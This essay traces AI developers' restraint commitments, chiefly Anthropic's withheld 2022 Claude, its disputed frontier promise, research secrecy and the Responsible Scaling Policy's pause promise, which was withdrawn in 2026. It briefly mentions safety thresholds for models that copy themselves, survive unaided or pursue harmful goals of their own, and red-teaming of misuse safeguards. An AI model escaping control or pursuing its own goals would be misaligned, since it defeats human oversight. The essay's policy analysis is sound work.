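In 2019 Leahy withheld his GPT-2 out of respect for OpenAI's safety concerns. It is harder to explain why, a year later, he helped start a project to copy GPT-3, which OpenAI was withholding. EleutherAI's blog post suggests one possible reason: large companies lose almost nothing by keeping a model behind a paid service and calling this a contribution to safety. OpenAI was earning money from GPT-3, so its caution perhaps deserved less deference. But a custom of respecting other developers' concerns won't last long if each developer can decide which concerns are sincere.

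Leahy's willingness to change his mind led to the restraint of 2019, but it also meant that nobody could predict from one decision what he would do next. Conjecture's policy partly solved this problem because it did not let Leahy publish a secret project alone. However, he and his co-founders controlled the company and could rewrite the policy.

The policy also depended on Conjecture continuing to exist. Without the company, the policy has no coordinator and no project teams to vote, but former employees still know what they learned there. Conjecture asked them to sign nondisclosure agreements, and it is unclear who would now enforce them.

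## Anthropic's early restraint: a withheld Claude and the question of the frontier

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice president for research when he and six senior colleagues resigned in late 2020. In early 2021 they founded Anthropic to build large language models and study how to make them safe. Jack Clark, who had defended the staged release of GPT-2, was another co-founder. Unlike MIRI, Anthropic had investors from the start, and by 2022 it had a model it could have sold.

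The common account that Anthropic used to hold back and then stopped combines three separate restraints. In 2022 Anthropic kept its first Claude model private. It also does not publish most of its capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI systems more able in general. And several people understood Amodei to have promised that Anthropic would not advance the frontier, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time.

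### The model Anthropic kept for research

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (8 March 2023) briefly explained that the company had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. The essay said that Anthropic had since begun deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

Perrigo wrote in *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 TIME profile, that Amodei had never seen a chatbot as powerful as Claude and feared that releasing it would start a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. So in the summer of 2022 he chose to do more internal testing instead. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," Amodei told Perrigo of the decision, "But it's not totally clear-cut."

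Amodei repeated the story on a podcast in February 2026. According to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026), he called the decision "very commercially expensive", and NDTV reported that Anthropic lost the lead in the market because of it. Perrigo thought the cost was probably billions of dollars. Nobody can check that figure, because a start-up with about 50 employees might not have had ChatGPT's success. But Anthropic clearly gave up a chance to be first when it was small and needed money.

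The delay probably achieved little. If releasing Claude in the summer of 2022 would have set off the same rush, withholding it postponed the rush by a few months at most, and perhaps not at all. When Anthropic shared its essay on a discussion forum, one reader guessed, with about 30% confidence, that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT partly because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. This was speculation, but a company that withholds a product can still alert its rivals by showing it to outsiders. Another reader replied that OpenAI's public launch had done far more than any leak to create the excitement, which seems right.

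While Anthropic was withholding Claude, it did not publish a condition for releasing it. The best evidence that it had one comes from Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, who later described a conversation with Amodei in late October 2022, a month before ChatGPT. Gwern understood that Anthropic would wait for someone else to release a more capable model and then catch up. Anthropic did roughly that. In March 2023 it said only that the gap between Claude and competitors' public models was "smaller", so Claude may still have been slightly ahead, but OpenAI announced GPT-4 the same month.

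The outcome is *completed as planned*, though the plan is known only from a private conversation that Gwern recounted more than a year later. Without that account, withholding Claude would be a sensible decision that Anthropic reversed when the reason for it weakened, which would not be a broken promise either.

### Frontier models and the money to train them

Anthropic wrote in its 2023 essay that it existed largely because safety research had to be done on frontier models. It gave four reasons. The most serious dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides to help a person judge the answer. Researchers also need to see how a method changes as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on them are likely to provide convincing evidence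 of the danger.

Anthropic acknowledged that this created a difficult trade-off. It wrote that it "must make every effort" to keep safety research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, but that research it considered vital would slow dramatically if the most careful researchers worked only with systems far behind the frontier.

The argument is valid up to a point, since researchers need a large model to study a failure that appears only in large models. But readers of the essay questioned whether this justified building ever larger ones. One pointed to an Anthropic paper on how abruptly new abilities can appear. Models almost always failed to add three-digit numbers until they reached a certain size, and then a slightly larger model got about 80% right. This reader argued that if nobody can predict such jumps, a cautious laboratory should stop scaling until it has worked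 out how the abilities of existing models arose.

The argument also doesn't require Anthropic to sell its best model. A laboratory could train a frontier model, study it in private and sell a weaker one, as Anthropic in effect did in 2022. The reason to sell the best model is money. Amodei told Perrigo that Claude 3 had cost between $30 million and $300 million to train. He expected frontier models in 2024 to cost about $1 billion each, and the trend pointed to about $10 billion for the generation after that. Anthropic's first funding round would have covered an eighth of the cost of a $1 billion model.

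Dubach's *Two Anthropics* and Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic* give most of the figures for the company's growth. Annualized revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate.

| Date | Measure | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | First funding round | $124 million |
| Mid-2024 | Total raised so far | More than $7 billion |
| End of 2024 | Annualized revenue | About $1 billion |
| Early 2025 | New funding round | $3.5 billion |
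| September 2025 | Valuation by investors | $183 billion |
| End of 2025 | Annualized revenue | $9 billion |
| February 2026 | Valuation by investors | $380 billion |
| February 2026 | Annualized revenue | $14 billion |

Anthropic's early funding came partly from people who worried about AI, including Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried invested $500 million through his firm FTX. By 2024 Amazon and Google were also investors. Letting others go first might please a donor worried about AI, but Anthropic would have to persuade investors who wanted a return.

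Amodei also made a broader case for competing, which he called a "race to the top". He argued that if a careful company succeeds commercially, its rivals will have to copy its safety practices. He compared the 2022 decision to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each company gains by releasing its model whatever its rival does, but both end up worse off than if they had both waited. He told Perrigo he wanted to change the incentives so that companies no longer faced this choice.

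In 2022 Anthropic withheld a model to try to avoid a race, but by 2024 it was trying to influence the race by doing well in it. The change is defensible, because one small company's restraint had not prevented the race. But a company can influence its rivals this way only if it stays near the frontier, so every new model a rival releases is a reason to build a better one. In February 2026 Amodei said on another podcast that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" (Fortune, 2026).

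### What Amodei told people about the frontier

Moskovitz, one of Anthropic's first investors, came away from talking to Amodei believing that Anthropic had a "commitment to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch".

In Gwern's more detailed account of the October 2022 conversation, Anthropic would invest heavily in building models at or beyond the frontier and use them for safety research, but "would only release access to second-best models". Others would set the pace, and Anthropic would follow closely enough to stay relevant. Gwern thought the first two public versions of Claude fitted this policy. Claude 2 could take in longer texts than any other good model available, but it was clearly weaker than GPT-4.

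Other people's accounts lend some support to Moskovitz's. A critic of Anthropic later reported that Nishad Singh, a former FTX executive, had formed the same impression as Moskovitz. In March 2023, a year before the dispute began, a reader of Anthropic's essay wrote that an employee had recently described the company's aim as staying near the front of the pack but not at the very front, to avoid accelerating the race. The reader's report is especially useful because nobody then had a reason to remember the conversation as a broken promise.

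Employees disagreed about how firm any of this was. Evan Hubinger, who joined Anthropic after leaving MIRI, said that while trying to understand its strategy before he joined, he never got the impression that it wouldn't advance the state of the art. He described the strategy as thinking carefully about when to release models and advancing capabilities for the sake of safety. Other employees said there had never been an explicit commitment, though staying behind the frontier might have been among the company's "de facto strategic priorities at the time". One employee had barely heard of the idea before 2024, while another reportedly said it was widespread in 2022.

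No known Anthropic publication contains the promise. In the 2023 essay, the company wrote that it aimed "to be thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities", which rules out very little. Amodei went further in an interview with the Future of Life Institute, where he said that Anthropic should not race ahead, build models far bigger than other companies' or "ramp up excitement or hype about giant models". He said it should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". A listener could easily have taken these opinions about what Anthropic should do as a description of what it would do.

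In 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic had not caused the acceleration that began in late 2022. Once it had happened, he said, "we did a lot of things to stay on the frontier". He was partly claiming that Anthropic had acted responsibly, but the remark also implied that the company did not intend to fall far behind.

Anthropic's message to investors was much more aggressive. In a leaked pitch deck, it predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Gwern saw no direct contradiction with the promise, because a company could keep its best model private and still deter newcomers, who would know that it could release something better as soon as they became a threat. Critics found this strained, because investors would naturally take "anyone" to include OpenAI.

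### The launch of Claude 3

Anthropic announced Claude 3 on 4 March 2024 in three sizes, the largest called Opus. In the announcement, reprinted in AIwire's *Anthropic Introduces Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), Anthropic said the family set "new industry benchmarks across a wide range of cognitive tasks". It also said Opus outperformed its peers on most common tests and was "leading the frontier of general intelligence". It planned frequent updates over the following months.

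Willison (2024), in *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic*, called the result "a really big deal". In the year since GPT-4 came out, no other model had beaten it so consistently, although the scores were Anthropic's own. Perrigo later wrote that Claude 3 was by some measures the most capable AI system available to the public at the time.

Critics argued that Anthropic had misled people whether or not Claude 3 led the frontier. If it did, the company had done what Moskovitz and others believed it had promised not to do, and if it didn't, the announcement was false. They also thought Anthropic had gained from the belief that it had made this promise. They reasoned that engineers who feared a race preferred to work for a company that was staying out of it, and that donors and other supporters thought better of Anthropic for the same reason. They said Anthropic must have known what many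 of these people believed, yet never corrected them.

This case is strong even without a written promise. Several people had a similar understanding, at least two of them from talking to Amodei directly, and Anthropic's behavior until 2024 was consistent with it. The critics' last point is the most convincing: a company that benefits from a belief about its plans should tell people when the belief is no longer true, even if it never put the plan in writing.

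The evidence has weaknesses, though. Gwern wrote about the conversation about 17 months later, and only once Moskovitz's account was public, so the two reports are not fully independent. Neither man is known to have notes or a message from Amodei. Listeners can also mistake a statement of current strategy for a promise. The word "meaningfully" in Moskovitz's version is vague, because nobody said how large an advance would count.

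Some defenders argued that Claude 3 had barely moved the frontier because it was not much better than GPT-4 on most tests, though they acknowledged that it did much better on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. OpenAI had also improved GPT-4 since its launch. Data Phoenix pointed out that the announcement compared Claude 3 with the original GPT-4 and an older version of Google's Gemini, while Anthropic's engineers reported higher scores for the newer GPT-4 Turbo. Willison's price list shows that OpenAI was already selling GPT-4 Turbo that day.

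Based on the numbers, the defenders have a reasonable case that the Claude 3 launch itself did not meaningfully advance the frontier. Their case is much weaker on the publicity, because Amodei had said that Anthropic should avoid creating hype, and the company then described its new model as leading the frontier while leaving the strongest competitor out of the main comparison.

Another defense was that the release was beneficial regardless of what Anthropic had said. *Anthropic AI made the right call* argued that if OpenAI had the only leading model, it could charge high prices and attract most of the investment, while several companies with similar products would have to split that investment and compete on price, leaving each with less to spend. But much of Anthropic's funding might never have gone to OpenAI, and closer competition could easily attract more money overall. The argument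 also has no bearing on whether Anthropic had made a promise.

Some people thought it naive to have believed such a promise. One wrote that a company with hundreds of employees and billions of dollars of investment was never going to hold back its best work for long. Others replied that the promise had seemed more plausible before ChatGPT, when nobody knew how much money was at stake. Both sides may be right, since a person can sincerely make a promise that becomes very hard to keep when circumstances change. But if Anthropic made such a promise, it was still responsible for telling people that the promise no longer applied.

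Hubinger said Anthropic had replaced its earlier approach with a more definite strategy under its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which allowed it to build and release more capable models as long as its safeguards kept up. Critics answered that they had not read the policy as permission to lead, because Anthropic had not presented it as a change of position.

### Whether Anthropic broke its word

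Amodei probably told Moskovitz and Gwern that Anthropic would avoid getting ahead of what others had released, but it is much less clear that he promised this would last indefinitely. He might have described the company's current plan and his listeners took it as a commitment, or he might have chosen reassuring words that committed him to nothing. He might also have made a sincere commitment and changed his mind when the market changed. The available evidence is not enough to tell which of these happened, so it does not show that he lied.

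Anthropic's restraint has certainly ended. Karpf wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (September 2026) that Anthropic was winning the AI race, had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was preparing to go public. On Anthropic's own index, which combines many tests, its best public model that November scored 179.4 and OpenAI's scored 176.4. The comparison favors Anthropic somewhat, because it tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one. Even so, a company with these results can't plausibly claim to let others go first.

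The outcome is *lapsed without announcement*. That label applies even if Anthropic never promised to stay behind the frontier, because staff accept that this may once have been a priority, and Anthropic is not known to have said when or why it stopped being one.

Amodei (2026) now describes the company's history differently. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that Anthropic had always sought a "middle way" between refusing to build AI and building it too fast, by showing that a company could be careful and still succeed commercially. He then called for the industry to slow its progress in capabilities. Sam Altman and Elon Musk replied favorably to the essay. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, Amodei defended the race to the top in October and cited newer examples of restraint, including holding back a model called Mythos for four months.

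### Keeping capabilities research private

In its 2023 essay, Anthropic wrote of capabilities research, "We generally don't publish this kind of work". Its reason, which concerned safety, was that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. The statement describes a practice without promising to continue it, and "generally" allows exceptions.

Anthropic defined capabilities research as work that makes AI better at any sort of task, including work that makes language models more efficient. It did publish methods for training models to be helpful, honest and harmless, which it classed separately as "alignment capabilities". One was Constitutional AI, which reduces the need for human feedback by using written principles and feedback from an AI system.

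The line between these categories is blurry. Anthropic acknowledged that its alignment methods were often economically valuable, since customers prefer a model that does what they ask. In the same essay, it cited Constitutional AI as an early sign that AI was helping to speed up AI research. Under a strict rule against advancing capabilities, Anthropic might have kept that method private too. It had good reason to share the method, because a safety technique helps more if other companies use it, but it never withheld everything that could speed up progress.

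Anthropic still withholds its main methods. It has not published the architecture of its Claude Fable models, the best it sold in late 2026, or explained in any detail how it trained them. It also limits what outside reviewers can publish. In October 2026 METR, which evaluates AI models, examined how far AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presented METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

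That explanation resembles the one from 2023, but Anthropic was then worried about the overall rate of progress, whereas this one concerns "other AI developers," who are also its competitors. Keeping a training method from them protects Anthropic's revenue whether or not it also protects the public by slowing a dangerous race. According to Perrigo, Anthropic's executives were already counting its proprietary algorithms in 2024 among the reasons it would stay independent and at the frontier.

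The secrecy probably also does less for safety now than it did in 2023. When Anthropic was behind, publishing a method could have helped the leaders move faster. Now that it is among the leaders, its research moves the frontier whether or not it publishes the methods, and its profits encourage others to invest.

Anthropic has recently become more open about how fast it is progressing. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave figures on how much of the company's AI research AI systems performed, how well the company oversaw them, and how it divided up its computing power. A larger disclosure followed on 4 December, when *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presented the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of a model's error in predicting text before the later stages of training.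 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, noted that laboratories rarely share such data and said he was responding to OpenAI, which had published its own record in November.

The figures appear in 机器之心's Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The loss fell from 0.313 for the first public Claude in March 2023 to 0.295 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2. Kaplan also included three unreleased Anthropic models. The newest, from November, had a loss of 0.225 and scored 186.3 on the company's index, almost seven points above Fable 5.2.

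Anthropic also revealed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Outsiders had generally assumed that these models needed more. Kaplan said that better algorithms had contributed more than computing power to the recent growth in capabilities, but he did not describe the algorithms.

These facts are useful to governments. California and New York use 10^26 operations as the threshold for some of their rules on frontier models. A law that relied on that number alone would miss many of Anthropic's models. Since June 2026 the company has been asking for a threshold of 10^25.

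Such disclosures are also useful to competitors. A laboratory that learns that a rival built a leading model with less computing power knows that better algorithms are possible and worth looking for, much as in Bostrom's example of the fission bomb. In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), one forum user worried that international agreements based on monitoring large computing centers would now be harder to enforce, because a secret project could need less computing power. Another pointed out that Anthropic had said "most" models, so the strongest ones may have used more. The same person then lowered an estimate of the size of an earlier Claude model from about 650 billion active parameters (those the model uses for each piece of text) to about 450 billion. Outsiders are still guessing at the design, but the disclosure gave them better information.

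Kaplan's decision to publish is weak evidence that Anthropic's secrecy is not purely commercial. He gave away information that laboratories usually guard, to help them agree on limits, but OpenAI had gone first, and a chart showing a powerful unreleased model is also good publicity for a company about to sell shares. The disclosure also fits poorly with Anthropic's 2023 aim of being thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities even without publication, though Kaplan could reasonably answer that governments need to know about a race before they can slow it.

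The commitment counts as *kept* for capabilities research, because Anthropic still withholds its methods and still gives a safety-related reason. It has never said, as OpenAI's chief scientist did about GPT-4, that competition is the more important reason. But secrecy is now so profitable that Anthropic would probably keep most of these methods private even if it stopped worrying about the pace of AI.

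## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: a written promise to pause, and its removal

Amodei's assurance about the frontier is known only from other people's recollections, but Anthropic put its promise to pause in writing. On 19 September 2023 the company issued the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which made the training and release of its models conditional on safeguards. Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models faster than it could put the required safeguards in place. It used "scaling" to mean making models more capable through more computing power or better algorithms.

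Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to British government proposals, called the promise to pause perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect". The promise went further than publication restraint, since Anthropic promised to stop building a model as well as to withhold it. It is also the easiest commitment in this history to check, because Anthropic published it, specified what would trigger a pause, and dated and numbered each revision.

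### The levels and their safeguards

Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely copied from the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. A model's level depended on how much it raised the risk of a catastrophe, meaning something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that would not have happened without the model.

| Level | What the model can do | Security for the weights | Conditions for use |
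|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing catastrophic (a chess program, for example) | None | None |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of danger, such as unreliable information about bioweapons | Enough to stop opportunistic thieves | Usage rules, training to refuse harmful requests |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs of being able to copy itself and survive unaided | Enough to make theft by criminals or terrorists unlikely | Experts try and fail to get catastrophic help from it, and software watches for misuse |
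| ASL-4 | Not yet defined | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2. Anthropic had to have ASL-3 security ready before it trained an ASL-3 model, because a thief could misuse the weights even if the company never released them. The conditions for use applied to Anthropic's staff as well as customers. For each kind of threat, world-class experts would spend at least "many dozens of hours" trying to get dangerous help from the model.

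A model might become dangerous during training before anyone noticed, so Anthropic built in a safety margin. It measured growth in "effective compute", roughly the computing power a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. It promised to test a model each time its effective compute grew fourfold, and every three months to catch later improvements. It designed the tests to give a warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. A model that fell just short of triggering a warning at one test would have grown only fourfold by the next, so Anthropic should have caught it before it became dangerous.

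If a test gave a warning, Anthropic could continue training only if it already had the next level's security measures in place. Otherwise it had to pause and find out whether the warning was a false alarm. If the danger was real, it could not resume until it had defined the next level and put its security measures in place. If the model had already reached the next level, Anthropic would lock down the weights immediately and decide whether to delete them.

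Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Customers would keep the models they already had, so a pause would slow the company's growth but not reduce its current sales.

In a footnote to the 2023 policy, Anthropic said it would not lower a model's safety level just because other companies' models were equally dangerous, since that could start a "race to the bottom". It made one exception. In an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, Anthropic could loosen its rules after consulting governments.

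But Anthropic's board could change any part of the policy, including the promise, as long as it first consulted the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders that helps choose the company's directors. The board didn't need the trust's consent, but it had to publish each change before it took effect.

### The revisions of 2024 and 2025

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promise to pause, with detailed rules for testing |
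| 2.0 | October 2024 | Promise kept, with more general rules for testing |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Duty to define the next level in advance dropped |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Promise to pause regardless of rivals removed |
| 3.1 to 3.4 | April to July 2026 | Thresholds revised, the trust given more power |

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still called the original policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic also reported that it had fallen short of its own rules in the first year by finishing one round of tests three days late, leaving some basic techniques out of others, and failing to design the tests in one area around the sixfold margin.

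These lapses were small, and Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing them, but it responded to two of them by relaxing the rules. It extended the testing interval from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse, and dropped the fixed margin because nobody could yet measure one reliably. Both reasons are plausible, but the changes left outsiders with less to check.

A more important change followed in March 2025, when version 2.1 dropped Anthropic's 2023 promise to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. The promise was meant to ensure that Anthropic wrote the rules for each generation of models before it had such a model and wanted to sell it. After Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May, critics accused it of quietly abandoning the promise. Anthropic answered that it had published a redline, a copy of the policy with the changes marked.

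The changelog in later versions of the policy supports Anthropic's answer. In it, the company wrote that it "decided not to maintain" the commitment because dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups. But the short notice on Anthropic's updates page mentioned only a new promise to reconsider all the thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The change was public, but Anthropic did little to draw attention to it, and someone who read only the notice would not have learned that the company had dropped anything.

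The timing is harder to defend, because Anthropic withdrew the promise less than two months before it would have had to keep it. On 14 May 2025, the same month it first had to meet the ASL-3 security requirement, it also narrowed the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop, excluding sophisticated employees and employees working under pressure from a foreign state. Anthropic argued, perhaps correctly, that misuse of its models to make bioweapons would more likely come from users who got around the safeguards than from theft by an employee.

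### What Anthropic removed in February 2026

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated the safeguards the company would adopt regardless of what its rivals did from those it thought the whole industry needed. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide safeguards that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The rewrite ended its promise to pause whenever its own safeguards fell short.

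Anthropic kept some firm commitments, including a promise to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. For more advanced dangers, it mostly replaced fixed requirements with goals and disclosure.

Anthropic lists its goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and describes them as "not hard commitments", though it promises to report publicly on whether it meets them. Some are demanding, such as the goal, described in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, of building an internal system at least as good at finding ways around its bioweapons safeguards as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic had only moderate confidence of success, but it declared the goal complete on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Another goal was only to launch some ambitious research projects on security, which it had done by April.

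A roadmap can motivate staff, and Anthropic says it will try not to weaken goals just because it cannot meet them. But failing to meet a goal does not affect whether the company may train or release a model, whereas the 2023 policy required a pause if safeguards were not in place.

Anthropic makes this disclosure in Risk Reports, which it must publish every three to six months. In each report, it explains what its models can do, what safeguards they have, and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. It must get an outside review if a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the risk. These reports give outsiders better information about the risks than the earlier policy did, but Anthropic still decides whether to proceed.

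Anthropic kept a much narrower promise to delay development and release. It applies if two conditions hold together:

- Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will have one imminently.
- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

Anthropic would then wait until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. In version 3.0, a "highly capable" model meant one that could compress two years of AI progress into one. A model that could help design a new pathogen would not count unless it could also speed up AI research that much.

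Anthropic also promised to delay if all its competitors at that level had strong safety measures and it had fallen behind them. Anthropic would need strong evidence about every one of them. If there were five such competitors, and each independently had an 80% chance of being able to show that its models are safe, the chance that all five could do so would be about 33%.

Under its new promise, Anthropic does not commit to any delay in the case between these two, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Yet it wrote in the same document that a situation of this kind looked likely enough to prepare for.

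The outcome for the 2023 promise is *openly withdrawn*. Anthropic published the new policy, explained the change and kept the old versions online. Nobody has shown that Anthropic broke the promise while it was in force. But the company ended the promise before the risk it was meant to control had gone away, so this is a clear case of erosion.

### Anthropic's reasons

Jared Kaplan explained the decision to TIME by saying that it did not make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". He added that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models. A board member wrote that the company wanted more flexible responses than "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

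That same month Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of about $380 billion. An open-ended pause could have been extremely expensive for a company growing so quickly. Kaplan's concern about rivals might have been entirely about safety, but it would also have suited Anthropic's commercial interest in keeping its customers.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it thought parts of the old policy had worked. It said the need to meet ASL-3 had pushed its staff to build better filters against bioweapons at a reasonable cost, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar policies within months. GovAI, a research institute that studies AI policy, adds in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that such policies became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

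Anthropic had also hoped that its thresholds would produce clear evidence of danger, which it could use to persuade governments and other companies to act, but the evidence was ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still unclear, and by the time such studies ended it had more powerful models. Governments had also moved slowly.

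Finally, a company acting alone might be unable to implement some of the later safeguards. RAND, an American research organization, had concluded that security strong enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough that it could easily comply, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

Withdrawing the promise was more honest than keeping it in name only. But most of Anthropic's explanation shows only why it couldn't promise to have the safeguards ready. In 2023 it had promised to pause if they weren't ready, and that promise was meant for cases where safeguards proved difficult. Ambiguous evidence of danger is also a reason for more caution, as Anthropic accepted when it activated ASL-3 without being sure its models required it. Only the argument about rivals gives a reason to keep going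 without the safeguards.

Anthropic acknowledged that no careless rival had yet forced this choice on it. The promise had therefore done little to constrain the company by the time it was dropped, but seemed likely to constrain it more. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had published an assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, then its newest model. The relevant threshold was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed it, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to show how it had dealt with the danger of a model pursuing harmful goals of its own.

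### Clauses that depend on rivals

OpenAI had already made rules that took its rivals into account. Its counterpart to the RSP is the Preparedness Framework, first issued in December 2023. The April 2025 version covers biological and chemical threats, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model has "high" capability if it could make existing routes to severe harm substantially easier, and "critical" capability if it could open up new ones. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a high-capability model, and for a critical-capability model it also needs them during development.

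The April 2025 version also allows OpenAI to adjust these requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and judge that an adjustment would not meaningfully add to them. It must also announce the adjustment, keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's, and share information to show that they are stronger.

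The reasoning is that OpenAI's safeguards do less good, and mainly inconvenience its own customers, if a criminal can get the same dangerous help from a rival's unguarded model. This argument is reasonable when one company faces one careless rival, but it becomes more dangerous when several companies have similar clauses, because each can use the others' conduct to justify its own.

Suppose companies A and B each test dangerous models for 12 weeks before release. Each may shorten its tests if the other appears to test for less time, as long as it still tests for a week longer than the other appears to. If each knows exactly how long the other tests, both keep testing for 12 weeks.

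But much safety work is secret, so suppose each company can see only three-quarters of the other's testing. B sees 9 of A's 12 weeks and cuts its own tests to 10. A sees 7.5 of those and cuts its tests to 8.5. B then cuts to a little under 7.5, and both continue down towards 4 weeks. Each believes throughout that it is the more careful company. If the clauses let each company match the testing it sees, the tests would shrink towards zero.

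OpenAI's duty to share information is therefore an important protection, because a company that knows more about its rivals is less likely to underestimate them. The duty would help most if every company had it.

One careless developer can also loosen the rules of several careful ones. If a third company released a dangerous model with weak safeguards, OpenAI could invoke its clause. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' safety measures would not apply either, because not all of them would have strong ones. Either company could then become less careful without breaking its published rules.

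Such clauses can also raise standards. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is clearly better than its own and no more expensive to adopt, although it does not promise to delay a model while it catches up. A company that offers to be careful if its competitors are too has more to bargain with than one that promises to stop whatever happens, because the offer gives competitors a reason to agree.

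Anthropic's main reply to its critics is that if a careful company paused alone, less careful ones would take the lead and set the pace. The careful company would then lose its influence and its ability to study the most advanced models. According to Semafor, the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

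The strength of this argument depends on whether the pause would outlast the company's lead, as in Bostrom's example of the safety mechanism. The 2023 promise set no limit on how long a pause could last, and waiting for security that RAND thought impossible could have taken years. Anthropic had good reason to reconsider a promise that might have removed it from the field altogether.

Anthropic could have kept a smaller promise, though, such as one to pause for up to three months whatever its rivals did. That would have given it time to fix problems while protecting most of its competitive position. A real pause by a leading company might also have done more to persuade governments than the ambiguous tests had.

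### Later versions and the delay of November 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In April, after readers asked for clarification, it added that it remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it to. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it "would strongly consider" such a pause to make its models safer. This indicates the company's attitude but is not a promise to pause.

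The Long-Term Benefit Trust gained some power. Since April it has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and the reviewers have needed its approval. If Anthropic finds that AI systems like its own impose a high risk on the world, it may still argue that its models add relatively little to the risk from everyone else's. When that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report. This is a useful check, but in 2023 Anthropic had refused to accept that argument at all.

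Anthropic also redefined "highly capable", the term on which its promise to delay depends. Under version 3.4, a model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A model also qualifies if AI progress has doubled in speed, automation is a plausible cause, and further acceleration seems likely. Steady or slowing progress does not count, even if it would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic wanted the threshold to identify the start of runaway improvement, but as a result, AI could be doing much of the research before the promise applies.

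In June 2026 Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was advocating a pause in AI development a few months after dropping its own pledge to do something similar. In October Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, included the abandoned promise in a list of complaints about Anthropic. In reply, Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility and listed costly things the company had done for safety, according to a summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

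Amodei used that flexibility on 30 November. He wrote in an essay, quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its filters against misuse were not yet good enough. It had also limited its employees' use of one model. Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported instead that Anthropic was delaying the training of its latest model by at least six weeks. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay.

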